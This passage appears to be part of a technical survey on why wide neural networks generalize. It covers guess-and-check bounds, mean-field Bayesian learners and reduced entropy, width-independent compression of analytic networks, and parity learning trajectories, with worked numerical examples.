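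A residual network trained one layer at a time learns all $n$ labels with a polynomial number of examples if the degree $K$ of the polynomials is fixed. Each block computes random features of the network's current predictions and trains only the weights applied to those features. Once the network predicts the simple labels confidently enough, later blocks can easily learn the labels that depend on them. With suitable intermediate labels, such a hierarchy can represent any circuit of polynomial size. Daniely points out that learning the same circuit from its final output alone could be intractable, for example if it computes a cryptographic function.

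Here the number of examples depends on the width, because the proof bounds the error by showing that the network fits the training set with a comfortable margin and then counting the trained parameters. With $D$ blocks of width $w$, $n$ labels and $N$ examples, the error bound is of order $D^2wn/N$, up to logarithms, so doubling the width doubles the number of examples needed for the same bound. The minimum width grows at least as fast as $n^{2K}$. For 100 labels and $K=2$, this contributes a factor of $10^8$ to the number of examples.

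## Infinitely wide learners and their small equivalents

If the number of examples needed for learning hardly depends on the width, it should stay finite as the width goes to infinity. Whether it stays finite depends on how the output scales with the number of neurons. One common scaling turns the network into a fixed kernel method, which can need far more examples than a small network. Under another scaling, the functions that a Bayesian learner with infinitely many neurons can learn from polynomially many examples are exactly those that small networks can compute.

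### Two ways to scale the output

Suppose the last hidden layer has $m$ neurons and the network computes

$$F(x)=\frac1{m^c}\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,h_i(x),$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the output of neuron $i$ and the weights $a_i$ are of order 1. Training has to change $F(x)$ by about 1.

If $c=1/2$, each term only needs to change by about $1/\sqrt m$ in the right direction. At $m=10{,}000$ that is 0.01 per neuron, and in the infinite-width limit the individual neurons don't change, so the network behaves like its NTK. If $c=1$, the output is an average, so the typical term has to change by about 1 at every width. This is the mean-field scaling, which Ren, Zhou and Ge used for their depth separation. Under this scaling, learning changes the distribution of the neurons even at infinite width.

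*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) cites proofs that fixed kernels need more than polynomially many examples to learn parities. But a small network can compute a parity using one steep neuron for each possible number of ones among the relevant bits, because the parity depends only on that number.

### Guessing until a network fits

Random sampling is easier to analyze than gradient training. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that repeatedly draws all the weights of a wide network at random until the network labels every training example correctly. A narrower network of the same depth, the teacher, generates the binary labels without noise. Chiang and colleagues (2023) named this procedure "guess and check" and found that its networks generalized as well as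 those trained by SGD. They could test it only on a few dozen training examples, because guessing takes too long with more.

Let $p$ be the probability that a random network computes the same function as the teacher. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the selected network has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on fresh examples if

$$N\ge\frac{\log(1/p)+3\log(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

After about $1/p$ guesses, one of the networks will compute the teacher's function. That network fits any training set, so the search ends within a list of about $1/p$ networks that the learner could have drawn before seeing the data. A network with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ labels all $N$ examples correctly with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N\le e^{-\varepsilon N}$. The chance that any such network on the list fits all the examples is at most about $e^{-\varepsilon N}/p$, which is tiny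 once $N$ is somewhat larger than $\log(1/p)/\varepsilon$.

To bound $p$, Buzaglo and colleagues let every weight and bias take one of $Q$ values, including zero, with equal probability. A wide network computes the teacher's function if some of its neurons copy the teacher's and ignore all the others. Suppose the hidden widths are $m_1^*$ and $m_2^*$ for the teacher, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ for the learner. Copying the teacher then fixes

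$$m_1^*(d+1)+m_2^*(m_1+1)+m_2+1$$

weights and biases. Each has the right value with probability $1/Q$, so $\log(1/p)$ is at most this number times $\log Q$.

The network from the first section has 100 inputs and two hidden layers of width 10,000. Copying a teacher with hidden layers of width 10 into it fixes 111,021 of its roughly 101 million parameters. With four possible values per parameter and $\varepsilon=0.1$, about 1.5 million examples are enough. Counting all the learner's parameters would give a bound of 1.4 billion examples.

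The remaining 100.9 million parameters can take any values, because they affect only neurons that the output doesn't depend on. This redundancy is why random weights tend to produce simple functions. A function that needs few neurons leaves most of the weights free, so a huge number of settings compute it.

The same thing happens with computer programs. Suppose we draw a random string of 1,000 bits and run it as a program, ignoring everything after the first end marker. We draw a given 20-bit program, including its marker, with probability at least $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. The same bound holds if the string has a million bits. If every function had exactly one description, this preference for short programs would disappear, and the number of examples needed would depend on the size of the learner rather than the size of the teacher.

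The network bound still grows in proportion to the width, because the copied neurons must give zero weight to every extra neuron. If each neuron has an adjustable multiplier, as in batch normalization, setting its multiplier and bias to zero switches it off. Copying the teacher then fixes only 41,112 parameters in the example, and the bound falls to about 570,000 examples.

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) study matrix factorization, a simplified setting where the learner represents an unknown matrix as a product of several others. They proved that guess and check generalizes worse in this setting as the width increases and better as the depth increases. They believe this is the first proof that guess and check can be worse than gradient descent.

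The teacher is also a strong assumption, because nobody knows whether a narrow network can label real images perfectly. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that their bound matches the ImageNet error rate of ResNet18, a standard image network, at about 30% if a teacher exists with one eighth as many channels per layer, or about 241,000 parameters. With noisy labels, the bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$.

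### Reduced entropy

Vaintrob and Hänni also start from random networks, but they use the mean-field scaling and let the width go to infinity. The inputs are strings of $d$ random signs, and the targets $y$ lie between $-1$ and 1. The networks have a fixed number of layers, with two hidden layers allowed, and all their weights are independent Gaussians. The activation must be bounded, like tanh, which excludes ReLU.

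For a network of width $m$, the probability of approximating the target to within squared error $\varepsilon$ by chance is roughly $e^{-ms}$, where

$$s(y,\varepsilon)=\limsup_{m\to\infty}\;-\frac1m\log\Pr\Big[\mathbb E_x\big(F(x)-y(x)\big)^2\le\varepsilon\Big].$$

This number is the reduced entropy of the target. It measures how improbable a good approximation is per neuron, so it doesn't grow with the width. For example, if $s=3$, a random network of width 1,000 is accurate with probability of about $e^{-3000}$, or $10^{-1303}$. Doubling the width squares this probability but leaves $s$ unchanged. (Approximate description length, the measure of Daniely and Granot, also depends only weakly on the width.)

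The guess-and-check bound is no help here. It contains $\log(1/p)$, which is about $ms$, so the number of examples would grow in proportion to the width. Vaintrob and Hänni use a different learner, which draws a network at random with a probability density proportional to

$$(\text{prior density})\times e^{-m\beta\hat R(F)}.$$

This is a Gibbs posterior, a standard Bayesian rule that favors networks with low training risk $\hat R$ without requiring a perfect fit. The constant $\beta$ sets how much the fit counts. The factor $m$ is necessary because a good approximation becomes less probable under the prior with each added neuron. Without it, the prior would overwhelm the data at infinite width.

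For a family of targets, one for each $d$, Vaintrob and Hänni proved that the following conditions are equivalent:

- The infinitely wide learner reaches a small population risk with a number of examples polynomial in $d$.
- A learner of some width polynomial in $d$ does the same.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, approximates the target closely.
- The reduced entropy of the target is at most polynomial in $d$.

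Infinite width therefore doesn't change which functions the learner can learn from polynomially many examples. But the polynomials' exponents are unspecified and increase with depth, so the infinitely wide learner may still need many more examples than the narrow one. The theorem also doesn't cover finite widths larger than polynomial, which Vaintrob and Hänni leave to a companion paper.

### Cloning and sampling neurons

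The proof needs a way to enlarge a small network and a way to shrink an infinite one.

Replacing each neuron in a network of width $W$ with a group of $q$ near-copies gives a network of width $m=Wq$. The output is an average over neurons, so copying the last hidden layer doesn't change it. Between hidden layers, only the total weight from each group to each new neuron has to be right, and the individual weights within a group can stay random. The copies in a group have nearly the same output, so random deviations in their weights that sum to zero have almost no net effect.

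Ignoring biases, a network with two hidden layers then has to match about $d+W+1$ numbers per unit of width. With $d=100$ and $W=10$, this is 111 numbers, whereas a network of width 10,000 has about 10,101 weights per unit of width. Each number only has to be right to within some tolerance, so the improbability per neuron is polynomial in $W$ and $d$ however wide the network becomes. A small network for the target therefore guarantees a low reduced entropy.

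We can shrink an infinitely wide network by sampling a finite number of neurons from its distribution. Suppose every neuron in the last hidden layer contributes a number between $-1$ and 1 to the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average over $n$ sampled neurons is off by more than $\delta$ at a given input with probability at most $2e^{-n\delta^2/2}$. There are $2^d$ inputs, so the chance of a large error at any of them is at most $2^{d+1}e^{-n\delta^2/2}$. For $d=100$ and $\delta=0.1$, about 15,000 neurons make this less than 1%, although there are more than $10^{30}$ inputs.

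The layer below is harder to shrink because each sampled neuron still receives input from infinitely many others. Vaintrob and Hänni divide the lower layer's output into uncorrelated components, ordered by variance. The variances add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\lambda$ components have variance $\lambda$ or more. The new network reproduces what the original has learned in these "active" components and replaces the others, the "lazy" ones, with fresh random values from the prior. Each lazy component is so weak that learning has hardly changed it, and the replacement changes the output by at most $\sqrt\lambda$ times a polynomial factor. Working backward through the layers gives a network of polynomial width that agrees closely with the infinite one at every input.

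This agreement leads to the sample bound. The infinite learner typically outputs functions close to a single class of small networks with bounded weights. That class doesn't depend on the data, so the uniform convergence argument from the first section applies to it. The number of examples needed therefore depends on the size of the small networks, not the infinite width. The learner also reaches a low training risk, because clones of a small accurate network give enough prior probability to networks that fit the data well.

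The converse also uses cloning. A network whose width is of order $N$ can memorize any $N$ examples, so the entropy per neuron needed to fit them is polynomial in $N$ and $d$. If the learner predicts well after seeing $N$ examples, accurate networks must have enough prior probability that the reduced entropy is also polynomial.

### Learning without gradient descent

The theorem's learner samples from the posterior. The theorem does not show that gradient descent finds any of these solutions, and Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that training algorithms sample from the posterior. Sampling could take exponentially long even when polynomially many examples are enough.

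Small networks can compute parities, so the Bayesian learner needs only polynomially many examples to learn them. But noisy gradient descent needs exponentially many queries (see the section on hardness), even when the network is infinitely wide.

The guess-and-check result has a similar limitation. Once $N$ exceeds the bound, the fraction of networks fitting the training data that have an error rate above $\varepsilon$ falls exponentially as $N$ grows. SGD could still generalize badly if it tended to reach this small group, since it doesn't sample fitting networks at random.

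### Shrinking one trained network

Another way to get a small equivalent is to compress a network after training, however it was trained. *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Wang and Ziyin, 2026) does this for networks of any fixed depth whose activations are analytic, meaning they have a Taylor series around every point, as sigmoid, tanh and GELU do. The new network has the same depth and stays within a chosen error $\varepsilon$ of the original at every input in a bounded region. The formula for its width doesn't contain the original width.

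A hidden layer of width $m$ contributes

$$y(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m v_i\,\sigma\big(w_i^\top f(x)\big)$$

to the next layer, where $f(x)$ is the output of the layers below and $v_i$ contains the outgoing weights of neuron $i$. Even if $f(x)$ has 10,000 coordinates, each neuron is ultimately a function of the $d$ input coordinates. We can therefore expand it as a Taylor series in $x$ and keep the terms up to degree $k$.

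To count these terms, think of a monomial $x_1^{r_1}\cdots x_d^{r_d}$ of degree at most $k$ as a way to distribute $k$ identical balls among $d+1$ boxes. There is one box for each coordinate, and the last box holds the $k-r_1-\dots-r_d$ unused balls. Arranging $k$ balls and $d$ dividers in a row describes every distribution exactly once, so the number of terms is

$$D_k=\binom{d+k}{k}.$$

Each neuron now corresponds to a list of $D_k$ coefficients. If there are more than $D_k$ neurons, some of these lists are linear combinations of the others. We can therefore keep at most $D_k$ neurons whose lists generate all the rest, delete the other neurons, and adjust the outgoing weights of the ones we keep to compensate. The new layer has the same Taylor terms up to degree $k$ as the old one. The error comes only from higher terms and is of order $(R/\rho)^{k+1}$, where $R$ is the largest length of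 an input and $\rho>R$ is a radius within which the series behaves well. An error of $\varepsilon$ requires $k$ of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which gives a width of order $(\log(1/\varepsilon))^d$ for fixed $d$.

With a suitable choice of surviving neurons, the outgoing weights grow by a factor of at most $D_k$. Wang and colleagues start with the last hidden layer and work backward, so that the enlarged weights belong to a layer they have already compressed. If they worked forward, they would have to expand neurons with larger incoming weights, which can reduce $\rho$.

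The table shows how strongly the width depends on the input dimension. The last column uses $R/\rho=1/2$ as an example and omits the constants.

| Input dimension $d$ | Degree $k$ | Neurons needed, at most | Error factor $(1/2)^{k+1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1,001 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 2 | 5,151 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 3 | 176,851 | 0.0625 |

With four inputs, a layer of 10,000 neurons can be compressed to about a tenth of its width with a small error. With 100 inputs, matching just the cubic terms can take more neurons than the layer has. Published estimates put the intrinsic dimension of common image datasets between about 10 and 50. But the theorem would apply only if the images lay exactly on a smooth surface of that dimension, and Wang and colleagues leave open the case of images that lie only near such a surface.

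This method doesn't work for ReLU, because the Taylor series at one point doesn't determine the function on the other side of a kink. But the sampling argument from the section on weight norms covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer. At a fixed path norm, it gives a width of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, which is much larger than this method's for small $\varepsilon$ but doesn't depend on $d$.

Wang and colleagues tested the construction by training five networks, each with two inputs and three hidden layers of 512 sigmoid neurons, on a smooth function. They then looked for the smallest compressed width at which the squared error was at most 5% above the original network's. The median was 28 neurons per layer, which reduces the number of parameters by a factor of 304. None of the five networks satisfied the condition $R<\rho$, so the theorem doesn't explain this success.

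### Why compression doesn't bound the number of examples

A compressed network makes almost the same predictions as the original, including the wrong ones. If the original has memorized random labels, so has its small equivalent, and both do no better than chance on new examples. Compression alone therefore doesn't reduce the generalization gap.

For a sample bound, we would need a class of small networks that we can specify before seeing the data, and a proof that training always ends close to a network in that class. The compression theorem provides neither, because its constants depend on the trained network. For example, $k$ grows with the logarithm of the outgoing weights, which can be larger in a wider network or in one that has fitted noise. So Wang and colleagues state the result for one fixed network, and don't claim that a single small width works for a family of networks of increasing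 width. Vaintrob and Hänni obtain a sample bound from small equivalents, because the reduced entropy of the target limits the size of those equivalents in advance.

Even when a small equivalent exists, a network of that size may be a bad starting point for training. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) studies parities of $k$ unknown bits out of $d$. A network with one hidden layer can represent such a parity using a number of neurons proportional to $k$. The learner in the paper receives only gradients with errors of size up to $\tau$, and its hidden neurons can't change until some gradient is larger than the errors.

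Singh and colleagues measure the variety of the initial neurons by their effective width, the number of independent functions needed to approximate all their outputs. For fixed $k$ and nonnegative initial weights, the effective width at which learning becomes possible is of order $d^{k-1}\tau^2$, up to logarithms. If $N$ fresh examples reduce the gradient error to about $1/\sqrt N$, then

$$N\times(\text{effective width})\approx d^{k-1}.$$

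For $d=100$ and $k=4$, the product of effective width and number of examples is about a million, ignoring constants, so an effective width of 100 requires about 10,000 examples and an effective width of 1,000 requires about 1,000. The upper bound relies on specially designed neurons and a nonstandard update rule, so ordinary training may do worse. But in this model, extra width at the start reduces the number of examples needed, even though the final function needs only a few neurons.
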